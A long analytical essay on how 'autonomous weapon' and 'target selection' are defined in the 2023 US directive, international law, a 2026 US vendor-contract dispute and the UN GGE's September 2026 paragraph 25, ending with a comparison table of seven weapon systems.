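### The missile that picks one ship from a group

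The Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM) is an American cruise missile that can find a ship with its own sensors when jamming has cut off satellite navigation and communications. The US Defense Department treats it as semi-autonomous. Critics of that label say a munition that chooses which member of a group to hit is already selecting a target.

The glossary gives the critics some support. A missile that approaches six ships and picks out the destroyer has identified an individual target for engagement, which is one of the two things the department calls target selection. The 2023 wording arguably helps the critics further. In 2012 the department could have said that people had "determined" that the ships were to be engaged and that the missile merely carried this out, but it is harder to deny that the missile *identifies* the destroyer.

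The reply is that the operator had already selected the target by deciding to attack the flotilla, even though the missile's software determines which of the six ships to hit. Under the glossary, choosing a specific group also counts as target selection, and the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon expressly covers one that engages a group an operator has chosen. The list of permitted functions also includes ranking selected targets.

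The reply is the better reading of the directive, but whether it answers the underlying worry depends on the group. Which of the six ships the missile hits hardly matters to anyone outside the flotilla if all are warships, but if one is a chartered ferry full of civilians, that selection may be the most important decision in the attack. The directive sets no upper limit on a group's size or spread, so two hundred tanks scattered across a province might count as one formation. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* raises a similar doubt about whether the department's categories are fine enough for different kinds of target groups.

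The reply was much weaker before 2023. A lawyer could have described every destroyer in an enemy's navy as a "specific target group" without contradicting the glossary, and that would have made Wednesday's missile semi-autonomous. The department closed that gap by excluding classes and models from the term.

### What "select" means in law

The legal meaning of "select" is no more settled than the military one. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, points out in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that most definitions of autonomous weapons depend on target selection, yet there is no authoritative account of what it involves. Sari starts with how armed forces select targets in practice.

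In a planned NATO operation, selection is a long process of elimination. Political leaders approve the sets of targets that planners may consider. Analysts find and describe targets and put them on a candidate list. Reviewers then check the intelligence and whether each target is a lawful military objective. Commanders rank the remaining targets and approve a final list. Just before firing, the crew must still confirm that the object in front of them is the one on the list. When a target turns up unexpectedly, people follow a shortened version of the same steps.

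No weapon in service does all of this. Even a weapon that searches for targets on its own uses a target profile that people wrote, in an area that people chose. Sari concludes that selection is never fully automated, and that we should ask which parts of it the human and the machine each do, rather than which of them selects.

He also considers a narrower meaning of "select", under which identifying a target is separate from deciding to attack it rather than something else. This has a precedent in the law of war. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, uses "select" for a choice among objects already known to be military. If several would give a similar advantage, the attacker must select the one likely to endanger civilians least. A missile choosing among six warships is selecting in this sense, which supports the LRASM's critics. The directive's glossary doesn't remove this point, because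 the department defined its terms only for its own purposes.

Sari still prefers a broad meaning of "select" that includes identifying targets. Under a narrow meaning, a developer could add a person who approves every target the machine proposes and then argue that the machine doesn't select. States in the United Nations talks have alternated between the two meanings.

The choice affects a legal duty. Under Article 57 of the Protocol, people who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that its target is a military objective. The United States has not ratified the Protocol, but Sari treats the duty as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty. He divides it into four parts:

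- gathering information
- judging how reliable that information is
- deciding whether the thing is a lawful target
- connecting that judgment to the actual object about to be hit

The last part explains why the directive's distinction between a group and a class matters legally. An operator can know that rocket launchers are lawful targets without knowing whether the shape on a sensor is a launcher or a lorry. An operator who chooses a particular launcher can check it before firing, but one who tells a weapon to find launchers cannot finish checking, because there is no particular object to check yet. In Sari's view, the weapon must then complete the check well enough to meet the legal standard, return control to a person who can, or break off the attack.

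This also helps in judging Tuesday's missile. If the crew has verified every ship in the flotilla, the main legal question left is whether the missile has found the right flotilla. If the crew has verified only that some of the ships are warships, the missile has to make the legally important distinction between those warships and the other ships. Sari notes that a homing missile moves gradually toward autonomous selection as its operators widen the search until it may hit any member of a class. The difference between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is therefore less sharp than the American definitions make it.

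The ICRC disagrees with this account of the law. It holds that people must make the legal judgments by the time they activate the weapon, and for every strike it might carry out. Sari objects that nobody can verify a target that no one has found, so the ICRC's position would imply that every autonomous weapon is unlawful, a conclusion the ICRC itself rejects. But this does not seem to follow for every weapon. A commander who sends a weapon for ten minutes into a patch of sea that contains only warships has done something very close to verifying each possible target in advance. The ICRC wants limits on area, time and target type for this reason. Sari's objection is much stronger against a weapon that roams for hours over a populated coast.

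### The contract dispute of 2026

In 2026 the meaning of autonomy became an issue in commercial contracts. A Pentagon order in January called for a policy requiring AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In February and March the Pentagon responded with what the magazine called "unprecedented coercive actions." It designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the two sides went to court.

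Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, used "fully autonomous", a term that does not appear in the directive, for weapons that take humans out of the loop entirely and automate both selecting and engaging targets. The department's definition of "autonomous" is wider, since it includes a gun that a sailor supervises and can switch off. Anthropic's restriction therefore covered fewer weapons, but it prohibited a use for which the department only requires a review.

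The company mainly argued that current models are not reliable enough for the job, while the government's argument was about who gets to decide. In a June memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (White House, 2026), the president ordered agencies to make sure that no company can block or disable an AI system on which American forces depend. Commanders, unlike software vendors, answer to elected leaders for how they use force, which is a serious point. But that doesn't mean a vendor must agree to sell for every purpose, and no definition of autonomy could have settled that question.

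OpenAI's own agreement with the department, reached at about the same time, relied on the government's rules. It allowed all lawful uses and barred the company's models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. It also cited the 2023 directive on testing.

That wording excludes much less than Anthropic's restriction, though the two sound similar. The directive requires appropriate human judgment and, for some weapons, senior approval. It doesn't require a person to choose or approve each target of an autonomous weapon. A contract that forbids such weapons only where policy requires human control therefore adds little to the policy. The contract's restriction could also weaken whenever the department rewrites that policy, unless the contract ties it to a dated text, as OpenAI says its agreement does. OpenAI also had other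 safeguards, including a limit to cloud use, which keeps its models from running on the weapons themselves.

The phrase "any lawful use" alone gives a vendor even less protection, because the directive is internal policy, not a statute, and a use can violate it without breaking the law.

### The revision ordered in June 2026

In the same memorandum, signed on June 5, the president told the department to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year after that. As far as the law allows, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the new policy, although they can grant waivers of up to a year. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that many people saw the contract rule as a response to the fight with Anthropic.

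The new directive was due in early September. It is unclear whether the department met that deadline, so the 2023 wording remains the best guide to what the United States means by an autonomous weapon. The memorandum does not define autonomy, but it does define "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A weapon could be highly controllable in this sense and still choose all its own targets.

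Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to the defense secretary because he worried the department would move too fast, NOTUS reported. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the previous update as a Pentagon official, was less worried, because the drafters had meant the 2023 text to adapt to new technology and because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. He thought Congress could usefully put the human role into law. The Senate's defense bill at that stage would have forbidden the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment". Its drafters took the phrase from the directive and, like the department, did not specify what such judgment involves.

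CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* made a more radical proposal: to treat the software that links the steps from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system in its own right. The directive currently leaves out most such software. A program that sorts intelligence and suggests targets applies no force, so it is presumably one of the "systems that are not weapon systems" that the department excluded in 2023. According to NOTUS, Claude reportedly helped to orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American campaign against Iran. The directive leaves open the gap that Murray described to the Lords. If an officer looks at a machine's list for two seconds and approves a target, and a guided missile then hits it, an operator has still selected the target under the directive and the missile is semi-autonomous.

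The CSIS proposal would cover that software, but it could easily cover too much, since the same chain may include satellite feeds, mapping tools and the radio that carries the order. A narrower change would keep the existing definition of a weapon and specify what an operator must know and check before a choice counts as selecting a target.

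## Wording a definition that 128 states could accept

The US Department of Defense can settle what "select" means by writing it into a glossary, but the GGE needs consensus among the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. One objecting government can block a phrase. The parties include the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel, as well as states such as Sri Lanka that want a binding treaty. They nevertheless agreed on a characterization in September 2026, which appears as paragraph 25 of the group's final report.

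Consensus requires only that no party object, so the 128 governments did not all have to like the result. The chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, made this point in the last week when he told members that, with 128 of them, the report could not simply add up what each wanted (United Nations, 2026, transcript for September 3).

### From an informal meeting to paragraph 25

The convention dates from 1980 and restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. Its parties took up autonomous weapons in 2013 by agreeing to hold an informal meeting of experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The Fifth Review Conference set up the GGE in 2016. In 2023 the parties gave it the more definite task of formulating "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which a later conference report repeated (United Nations,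 2025). The proviso allowed governments that oppose a treaty to join the drafting without conceding that the elements would ever bind anyone.

In den Bosch introduced a "rolling text" in 2024, a draft that he revised after each round of comments. The group spent 30 days in formal meetings over three years, plus many informal ones. It struggled with the characterization from early on. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists a revision of the draft's first part on September 3, 2025, more suggestions for it on September 4, and a note from the chair on critical functions on September 5.

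The chair kept up a similar pace in 2026, issuing a new version on June 5, a draft final report on July 7 and further suggestions on August 11. UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office, also lists a set of suggestions dated August 31 that covers only paragraph 25. When the chair circulated a revised report on September 3, he asked delegations to leave that paragraph alone for the moment because he was still working on it.

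EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) dates the agreement to September 4, while Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) puts the end of the meeting in the early hours of September 5. On the last evening, the chair proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic fiction by which a meeting that overruns still officially ends on its scheduled last day.

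### What changed after December

In the December 2025 draft, the CCW GGE on LAWS characterized a lethal autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated combination" of at least one weapon with technological components. The combination had to be able to identify, select and engage a target with no human operator intervening in those tasks. Under notes A and B, a weapon still counts even if a human operator sets the parameters of its targets, or if someone uses it in a way that kills nobody. Under note C, the group could later change the wording and exclude certain types of system.

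The chair explained the final version of paragraph 25 a few hours before the group adopted its report, and the United Nations transcript of that session records his explanation. It shows where the main differences lie:

| Point | December 2025 draft | September 2026, as the chair explained it |
|---|---|---|
| The machine's part | It "can" identify, select and engage a target | It "is capable of" doing so, and these words also govern the manner of engagement |
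| A person sets a category of targets | The system stays in | The system stays in |
| A person chooses a specific group of targets | No rule | The system falls out |
| A use that kills nobody | The system stays in | The system stays in if it has the capability |
| The purpose of the design | No rule | Irrelevant |
| Later changes | Possible | Possible |

The new exclusion, for weapons whose targets a person has chosen, is the most important change. On August 31, Norway complained that the June version, which contained the exclusion, was a marked step back from the previous draft. According to the United Nations (2026) transcript of that day's debate, Norway also said that it is easier to narrow a broad characterization later than to widen a narrow one once states have set it.

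Pakistan pointed out that the paragraph by itself does not forbid, permit or require anything, so not every word had to be watertight. France and Chile made similar points. That limited role probably made agreement possible. But delegations still argued over single words, because every later rule would apply only to what the paragraph covered. The United States, for example, asked for "human beings" instead of "humans", arguing that "human" is normally an adjective.

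### "Identify" beside "select" and "engage"

In an earlier draft, the characterization could cover a weapon that engaged targets and either identified or selected them without a person. By December, a weapon had to do all three. Norway called this change a big concession on its part. Italy favored it because it wanted the characterization to cover only weapons with autonomy in all three critical functions.

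A homing missile shows the difference between identifying a target and selecting one. Suppose an officer picks out a truck in a photograph, and the missile flies off, recognizes that truck and destroys it. The missile identified and engaged the target, but the officer selected it. A definition that requires only identification and engagement would cover this missile, while one that also requires the machine to select the target would not. A government with a large stock of homing missiles would naturally prefer the second definition.

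A state could exploit the longer list by having an analyst label every vehicle in an area as hostile, letting the machine decide which ones to destroy, and then claiming that the machine never identified anything. That claim depends on what "identify" means when a sensor matches a shape to a stored profile. On an ordinary reading, a machine that has to find the labeled vehicles again is identifying them, so the argument looks weak, but a government that wants to keep its weapon outside the definition might still try it.

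South Africa wanted to go further and write "positively identify", hoping to bring some certainty into the characterization and help with later accountability. Norway agreed with the aim but saw that a weapon that often mistakes a bus for a troop carrier can't positively identify its targets. The characterization would therefore not cover it, a problem like that of Schuett's driverless car that fails to recognize pedestrians. Reliable identification belongs among the duties, so that a weapon without it breaks a rule.

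### Weapons in several pieces

An autonomous weapon can consist of several separate devices. A radar on a hill may find a vehicle, a computer in a truck may classify it, and a launcher in the next valley may fire. None of the three identifies, selects and engages a target by itself. The words "functionally integrated" were meant to cover such systems.

Russia wanted a broad characterization here, though it had resisted one on other points. It said the paragraph had to cover systems whose attack elements and supporting elements, such as target selection and command and control, are in separate units. The chair had moved "functionally integrated" so that it described the components, and Russia suggested putting it back in front of "combination", where it had been in December. France also read the paragraph as covering components in different places.

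Israel objected that weapons rely heavily on outside information, and that the word "functionally" could draw in things that merely supply that information. It proposed "their integral technological components" instead. A weather satellite may well help guide a missile, but it would be strange to call the satellite part of an autonomous weapon, or to require a legal review of the missile to cover it. India had a related worry about civilian industry, because the same chips and cameras are used in many more peaceful machines than military ones. It wanted an additional paragraph to protect peaceful uses.

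Israel's wording has a weakness, though. If a drone sends its pictures to a distant server that picks the targets, the owner might say that the server isn't "integral" to the drone because it serves other purposes too. The drone alone would then be an aircraft carrying a camera and a bomb, and nothing in the system would count as an autonomous weapon. A definition that depends on physical packaging therefore gives engineers a reason to move target selection off the weapon.

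The United States offered the most careful wording. It disliked "functionally integrated" but was willing to describe components "whose integrated functions enable the system" to identify, select and engage a target. This makes it clear that the whole system performs the functions, however many physical units it consists of. India and Israel said they could consider supporting this wording, and Switzerland was flexible. The chair thought that everyone wanted more or less the same thing and just had to find the words. That seems about right for Russia, France and the United States, but Israel wanted a tighter boundary than they did.

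None of these versions would cover software that only recommends targets to an officer, so they also leave open the gap that Murray described to the House of Lords.

### "With lethal force" and "causing death"

The group's mandate concerns *lethal* autonomous weapons, so several states wanted the opening sentence to include lethality. They did not all want the same words:

- The United States, India and Israel proposed that the system engage a target "with lethal force".
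- Russia proposed that it engage a target "causing death to a person".
- China wanted a statement that these systems are designed to kill people and are capable of doing so.

Russia argued that without such words the characterization would also cover cases in which a weapon damaged only infrastructure and killed nobody, which would go beyond the mandate. India insisted on its addition and offered to give up subparagraph (b), the successor to note B, in return.

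France replied that the law of war does not define lethality and that inventing a definition was undesirable. It thought the characterization should cover systems made to damage or destroy objects as well as those made to injure or kill people. Austria agreed that "lethal" is not a category in that law. Switzerland thought that either phrase would give lawyers new boundaries to argue about, and wanted to keep the opening sentence and subparagraph (b) as they were.

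Norway had the best argument against the Russian version. If a weapon counts only when it causes death, nobody can classify it until someone has used it and the result is known. Legal review before deployment would be impossible, because the reviewers would not yet know whether the weapon was one they were supposed to review. Russia had explained that it wanted to exclude cases in which nobody died, so reading the phrase as a description of what the weapon *can* cause would avoid Norway's objection but defeat Russia's purpose.

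"With lethal force" is better, since it can describe a kind of force rather than a result. But it's still unclear whether the phrase covers an autonomous drone that hunts radar antennas, which carries enough explosive to kill a crew but on most nights may hit only an unattended antenna. Subparagraph (b) explicitly includes such a weapon, so India's offer to delete that subparagraph would have introduced the ambiguity and removed the text that resolves it.

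There is also a humanitarian reason to cover attacks on objects. The law of war protects homes, hospitals and water plants as well as people. A weapon that wrongly destroys a town's only pumping station may cause more suffering than one that wrongly shoots a soldier, and that suffering may come weeks later.

In den Bosch treated the opening sentence and subparagraph (b) as a package and warned against removing parts of it. On September 4 he stated for the record that the two belong together and that the words "is capable of" apply to everything after them, including how a system engages its target. This makes the dispute over "lethal" much less important. However a government interprets the word, the test is what the weapon is able to do, so a weapon can meet the definition even if it kills nobody on a particular night.

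### "Designed to" and the incendiary-weapons protocol

The case for defining weapons by their design is stronger than its opponents in Geneva acknowledged. Israel argued that international law, including the convention's own protocols, normally defines weapons this way because the design shows the intended use. Under its mandate, the group had to take the example of those protocols into account. A pure capability test would also cover many ordinary homing missiles, a problem the American directive avoids by making intended use a criterion.

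The convention has already tried a design test, with poor results. Its 1980 protocol on incendiary weapons covers a weapon "primarily designed to set fire to objects or to cause burn injury to persons". It excludes munitions with incidental incendiary effects, such as those for making smoke or lighting up a battlefield. White phosphorus munitions are used for both purposes, so they can fall outside the definition even though white phosphorus sticks to skin and burns down to the bone.

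So the protocol doesn't count a white phosphorus shell built to make smoke as an incendiary weapon, even if it causes the same burns as a shell built to cause them. The protocol forbids armies to attack targets among concentrations of civilians with incendiary weapons dropped from aircraft, and it restricts the use of other incendiary weapons against such targets. These rules don't apply to the smoke shell. The general law of war still does, but the protocol was presumably meant to add to that law.

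India knew about this problem and tried to avoid it. It said that "designed to" would be more appropriate than "can", though it would not insist, and that the trouble with the incendiary-weapons protocol came from the word "primarily". This is a fair distinction. Suppose an anti-ship missile has an emergency mode in which it chooses its own targets. Its makers designed it to do so, though not *primarily*. Dropping "primarily" would therefore cover weapons with several purposes, but not the smoke shell, whose makers can say that they never designed it to burn anyone.

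China's wording, which defined the systems as designed to kill people, would have excluded even more weapons. Norway observed that makers design most weapons to produce an explosion or an impact, which an army may use for various purposes, and not specifically to kill people. The maker of an anti-tank drone could say that it is designed to destroy tanks, and the definition would then exclude it even though tanks have crews. Norway thought that such a test would cover only anti-personnel weapons, and that design intent is very hard to prove. Switzerland likewise warned that the test would shift attention from what a system can do to what somebody says it is for.

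The chair was also hesitant. He noted that the phrase came from another protocol, and joked that he did not have that protocol hanging over his bed as the convention's most glamorous piece of drafting.

His statement of September 4 settled the question for the time being. The characterization does not depend on what a system was designed for or on its primary function, and he recorded that the group had considered proposals based on those criteria and had not adopted them. The mention of "primary function" seems to be a direct response to the incendiary-weapons precedent.

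This choice is clear, and it is the better one for a text that rival governments must apply to each other's weapons, because an inspector can test what a weapon does but not what its designers were thinking. The choice also revives the British government's 2024 objection about weapons whose controls never let them act autonomously. If a software lock keeps a missile from choosing its own targets, it is unclear whether the missile is incapable of choosing them or capable but locked, and an update that takes a few minutes to install could change the answer.

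### Choosing a category and choosing a target

The group dealt with existing missiles in subparagraph (a), which has two sentences, called here the *inclusion sentence* and the *exclusion sentence*. Under the inclusion sentence, a weapon stays within the characterization even if a human being has set a range of potential targets, or their characteristics. Under the exclusion sentence, a weapon falls outside it if the people who plan, decide on or carry out the attack have themselves determined the specific target or group of targets.

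Each half makes sense on its own. Somebody always gives a weapon its target profile, so if that were enough human involvement, no weapon would be autonomous. If an officer has chosen a particular bunker, the missile that flies to it hardly belongs in a debate about machines choosing whom to kill. Brazil understood the exclusion sentence as keeping out "fire-and-forget" weapons, which need no guidance after launch and have long existed. Türkiye said it could accept changes elsewhere in the paragraph only if the exclusion was kept in full.

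Pakistan argued that the inclusion and exclusion sentences might conflict. In practice, soldiers pick out a group of targets by its characteristics, such as the tanks in one sector or the launchers along one road. If a group chosen this way counts as one that personnel have determined, the exclusion sentence exempts the weapon. But the inclusion sentence was meant to cover exactly those weapons whose users had set only the characteristics. The paragraph would then cover very little.

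Pakistan said the definition would exclude the kind of weapon that gave rise to the talks, a munition that an army sends against a category of objects, over a wide area and for a long time, and that chooses when to strike. Pakistan preferred to return to wording the chair had suggested in March, which mentioned a specific target or targets but not groups. Failing that, it wanted the word "specific" in both places, and a statement on the record that a group defined only by its characteristics is not a specific group.

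Israel feared the reverse, that the *inclusion* sentence would override the exclusion. It thought "determining a set of potential targets" was too close to choosing the targets, so the definition might cover a weapon that merely carried out a human choice. It asked to return to an earlier version, in which the human sets the *characteristics* of potential targets. China wanted to delete the inclusion sentence because it thought the sentence might cover ordinary missiles. The United States found the reference to characteristics unclear and redundant, but it was open to a phrase about setting criteria for the system to engage a target.

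Delegations as far apart as Pakistan and Israel both found that the two sentences overlap, so the overlap is probably real. Norway also thought the relation between the sentences was not entirely clear, but accepted this as constructive ambiguity, meaning wording that each side can accept because each reads it in its own way. Such wording can work in a diplomatic report, but it would be dangerous in a scope clause, because an army could rely on the reading that exempts its own weapons.

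### A specific group, or a group of specific targets

In August, the chair addressed the problem by adding one word, so that personnel would have to determine the specific target or *specific* group of targets. He considered this a stylistic change that clarified the existing meaning.

The ICRC wanted "specific" to describe the targets rather than the group, so that the text would read "group of *specific* targets". It argued that the law of war allows attacks only on specific military objectives, so each member of the group has to be specific even when they stand close together. Otherwise someone might read "group" as a class, such as tanks in general, and a weapon that picked its own tanks would fall outside the definition. Switzerland, Austria, Norway and Brazil also preferred the ICRC's wording. The Swiss delegate gave the example of all tanks in a populated area over an extended period,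 which someone might call a specific group.

In den Bosch had already rejected the order "group of specific targets". If each member is a specific target, he said, mentioning a group adds nothing, because the paragraph already covers specific targets. Russia would accept "specific group of targets" as a compromise, but not "group of specific targets". Because the states decide by consensus, Russia's objection was a serious obstacle, and the chair's order prevailed.

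The two versions differ more than they seem to. Suppose an officer watches nine trucks leave an enemy depot, confirms that five of them carry shells, and sends a drone to attack "that convoy". The chair's wording excludes the drone because the convoy is a specific group. The ICRC's wording may well cover it, because the officer has not determined that the other four trucks are targets. One of them might belong to an aid agency that joined the convoy for safety.

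Both wordings would exclude the drone if the officer had checked all nine trucks, and both should cover it if the order had been to attack supply trucks on the coast road. In practice, then, they differ on groups that someone has seen but not fully checked, which must be common in war.

Brazil argued that a munition that can wait for days before striking raises the same concerns as an autonomous one, even though a person chose the target. A drone ordered to destroy one particular truck may search for it for hours or days, and by the time it strikes, the truck may be standing outside a school. An ordinary fire-and-forget missile arrives within minutes, so its crew has a fair idea of what it will find. Brazil proposed that a weapon should fall outside the definition only if personnel also determine "the time and circumstances of the engagement".

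Switzerland supported the idea. Norway called it promising but wanted time to consider it, and Peru was interested. Nigeria, an observer at the talks, backed it later that day, according to the United Nations transcript. Cuba had a broader version of the same concern. It argued that choosing a target at the planning stage does not guarantee control when the weapon strikes, so it wanted any exclusion to require human control throughout a system's life.

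Brazil was right about the danger, but its wording would have been hard to apply. No missile crew determines *all* the circumstances of a strike, even one that is five minutes away. A strict reading would therefore have covered the fire-and-forget weapons that Brazil was content to leave out, while a loose reading might have excluded a drone ordered to strike "some time this week". A limit on the minutes between the last human check and the strike would be easier to enforce, though states would surely argue about the number.

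Such a limit could instead be one of the duties, and the December draft did contain a provision on the duration and geographical scope of operations. But those duties apply only to systems inside the characterization. Norway, which had noticed this, thought that weapons with a long running time or a wide search area deserved attention even when an operator had chosen the target, and that the operative rules were the better place to deal with them. The exclusion sentence puts these weapons outside the characterization, so the operative rules don't apply to them.

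### The chair's understanding of September 4

Before the final adoption, which took place without a vote, the chair read out how the group understood the paragraph. He said that the disputed phrase "specific group of targets" means a grouping determined by the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack, such as a particular formation. A category or class of objects is not a specific group in this sense. If the system itself works out which objects within the category to identify, select and engage, the inclusion sentence applies and the definition still covers the weapon.

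Pakistan did not get the wording it wanted, but the meaning is very close to what it had asked for. The definition also resembles the American directive of 2023, which counts a flotilla, but not a class of ship, as a specific target group, so it should not have been hard for the United States to accept.

Some cases remain doubtful. Suppose the officer at the depot orders the drone to attack any truck that leaves before midnight. The officer has defined the group by place and time, without naming a type of truck, and may consider this specific. But nobody has seen the trucks yet, and the drone will have to identify which objects belong to the group. Under the chair's explanation, the drone should probably still fall within the definition. A government that wanted to exclude it would argue that its personnel had determined the grouping themselves.

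The understanding doesn't address Brazil's point about time. A drone that spends two days looking for one known truck seems to fall outside the characterization, since a person has chosen the specific target.

The exclusion sentence is also in some tension with the chair's statement that what matters is what a system is capable of doing. The exclusion depends on what people do in a particular attack, so the same drone could meet the definition one day and not the next, as the navy's missile did under the American directive. This is manageable for rules on the use of weapons, since a commander can check each time who is choosing the target. But rules on testing and legal review apply before deployment, when there is no attack to check. The sensible solution is to apply those rules to any weapon that *could* choose its own targets, and to use the exclusion only for rules about a particular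 attack. The chair's emphasis on capability supports that reading, but he did not state it explicitly.

The chair read the understanding out in a formal session and asked whether anyone wanted to respond. Only Türkiye took the floor. It first said that it would not talk about paragraph 25, but later added that it took the characterization to be descriptive and open to future understandings. No state contradicted the chair's account there, so it is good evidence of what the group meant. Lawyers may turn to the record of negotiations when a treaty is ambiguous, but paragraph 25 is not part of a treaty, and governments may read it differently when something depends on its meaning.

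### What the governments gave up

The characterization remained fairly broad, but the duties attached to it were reduced. In the December draft, states "shall refrain from manufacturing, otherwise acquiring, stockpiling, or transferring" systems that they cannot use lawfully. The chair removed the paragraph on this subject on September 3. Some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, and he thought that "should" might weaken existing obligations. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal.

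Human Rights Watch judged the final report "significantly watered down". At a preparatory meeting the following week, Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced last-minute changes, some of them fundamental, and that important paragraphs were gone, according to the United Nations transcript. Türkiye stated for the record that the elements create no new legal obligations and that even the word "must" refers only to obligations each state already has.

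The agreement on a broad scope is weaker evidence than it seems of what states would accept in a binding treaty. A government that might have fought hard to keep its missiles out of a ban has much less reason to keep them out of a list of good practices. Still, no delegation described the broad scope as a trade for weak duties, and the duties were disputed for other reasons.

### What the Review Conference decided in November

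The GGE sent two recommendations to the convention's Seventh Review Conference, which met from November 16 to 20, 2026. The group asked the parties to consider and endorse the set of elements, without prejudice to later discussions, and to decide by consensus how its work should continue.

Many governments wanted negotiations to begin. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 countries when it called the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later, the number of supporters had passed 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Austria said another mandate only to deliberate would not settle anything the GGE had left unsettled. Russia wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion and saw no convincing case for new restrictions or prohibitions.

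The conference ended with minimal consensus, according to Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026), and could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a legally binding ban. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to opposition from the United States and Russia.

The parties' undertaking to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" formally goes further than the 2023 mandate, which covered only *elements* of an instrument. But an instrument can be a political declaration or a treaty, and "by consensus" gives every party a veto over the text.

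The status of paragraph 25 in that instrument is open as well. Switzerland stressed in August that the paragraph was a working characterization and not the final scope provision, and the chair said the same. Subparagraph (c) lets the parties change the characterization and exclude types of system. India and Israel can therefore ask again for "lethal force", and China for a design test. Brazil can again raise the case of the drone that waits for two days, which will probably be more common by then.

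## Running the same weapons through each definition

A drafter can settle some arguments like those over paragraph 25 early by testing each proposed wording against the same set of weapons. Boulanin and Verbruggen recommended in 2017 that the Geneva delegates work from case studies, and suggested loitering munitions and swarms of small drones. UNODA lists four workshops on combat scenarios that UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, hosted during the group's last session in 2026. The workshops dealt with whether a given use would be lawful, but a drafter first has to know whether the rule covers the weapon.

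The tester first describes how each weapon finds and strikes its target, avoiding the words "autonomous" and "select" because people disagree about what they mean. The tester then lists the weapons the rule ought to cover, given its purpose, and only after that applies the definition's wording, noting every case in which two careful readers could disagree. Finally, the tester changes one fact about a weapon, such as who picks the target, and checks whether the answer changes when it should. Most test cases should be borderline, since any definition will classify a rifle correctly.

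### Seven systems

The technical details of Phalanx and the Harpy come from Boulanin and Verbruggen and from Sari.

- *Anti-vehicle mine.* A soldier buries it and leaves. It explodes when a vehicle's weight or magnetic field triggers the fuze, whoever the vehicle belongs to.
- *Phalanx.* A radar detects an object near the ship. A computer checks whether the object is approaching, whether its path leads to the ship and whether its speed is within set limits. In automatic mode, the gun then fires unless a sailor stops it.
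- *Fire-and-forget missile.* A soldier locks the missile's seeker onto a particular tank and fires. The missile follows the tank's heat or radar signature and needs no more guidance.
- *Harpy.* This Israeli loitering munition flies to an area its users have chosen and searches for radar signals. It compares each signal with a library of hostile signatures and dives on a match, and nobody confirms the target.
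- *Locked-on drone.* In Ukraine, operators fly small explosive drones by video link, which jamming often cuts on the final approach. On some models the operator marks a target on the screen, and software steers the drone into it even if the link fails.
- *Single-target searcher.* An officer gives a munition images of one particular truck, and it searches for hours until its sensors find a match. This case is hypothetical, but one version of the Harpy could already loiter for nine hours in 2017.
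- *Target-recommendation software.* Israel's Habsora reportedly cross-checks intelligence, such as whether a flagged phone is at a certain address, and suggests targets to analysts. A person decides, and a separate weapon strikes.

### The results

In the table, an asterisk marks an answer that the institution behind the definition has given for that type of system. The other answers are unofficial readings of the definitions. The American column uses the 2023 directive.

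| System | UK 2017 | China 2018 | US 2023 | ICRC | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-vehicle mine | No | No | No* | Yes* | Doubtful |
| Phalanx | No* | No | Yes | Yes* | Yes |
| Fire-and-forget missile | No | No | No* | No | No |
| Harpy | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Locked-on drone | No | No | No | No | No |
| Single-target searcher | No | No | No | Doubtful | No |
| Target-recommendation software | No | No | No | No* | No |
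| **Clearly covered** | **0** | **0** | **2** | **3** | **2** |

The British and Chinese definitions cover none of the seven weapons. Britain's exclusion was deliberate, since its defence ministry said in 2017 that no autonomous weapons existed. China's definition excludes them because its fifth feature is evolution, and Boulanin and Verbruggen found that the target-recognition software in existing weapons could not learn new target signatures once deployed. The mine comes closest to meeting China's definition, with four of the five features. The Harpy is far more sophisticated but has fewer of the features, because it attacks only radars and so isn't indiscriminate.

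The other three definitions classify five of the seven systems the same way. Asking whether the operator knew of the particular target when switching the weapon on nearly reproduces their classifications. The United States' *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) treats the use of autonomy against "specific targets that the commander or operator did not know of" as a separate case. A Phalanx crew doesn't know which missile will arrive, a Harpy crew doesn't know which radar will be switched on, and a soldier who buries a mine doesn't know which vehicle will come. In the missile, drone and searcher cases, someone had a particular target in mind.

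The answer to this question does not depend on how clever the machine is. This fits the United States' explanation that its definitions depend on the function people hand over, not on how sophisticated the machine's reasoning is.

### Mines, guns and missiles

The ICRC's legal adviser accepted that a mine is a rudimentary autonomous weapon, while the American directive excludes mines by name. Paragraph 25 is harder to apply to mines. Sari reports that the GGE has left them to another of the convention's protocols, which already regulates them. He adds that a typical mine merely reacts, without applying criteria or comparing targets.

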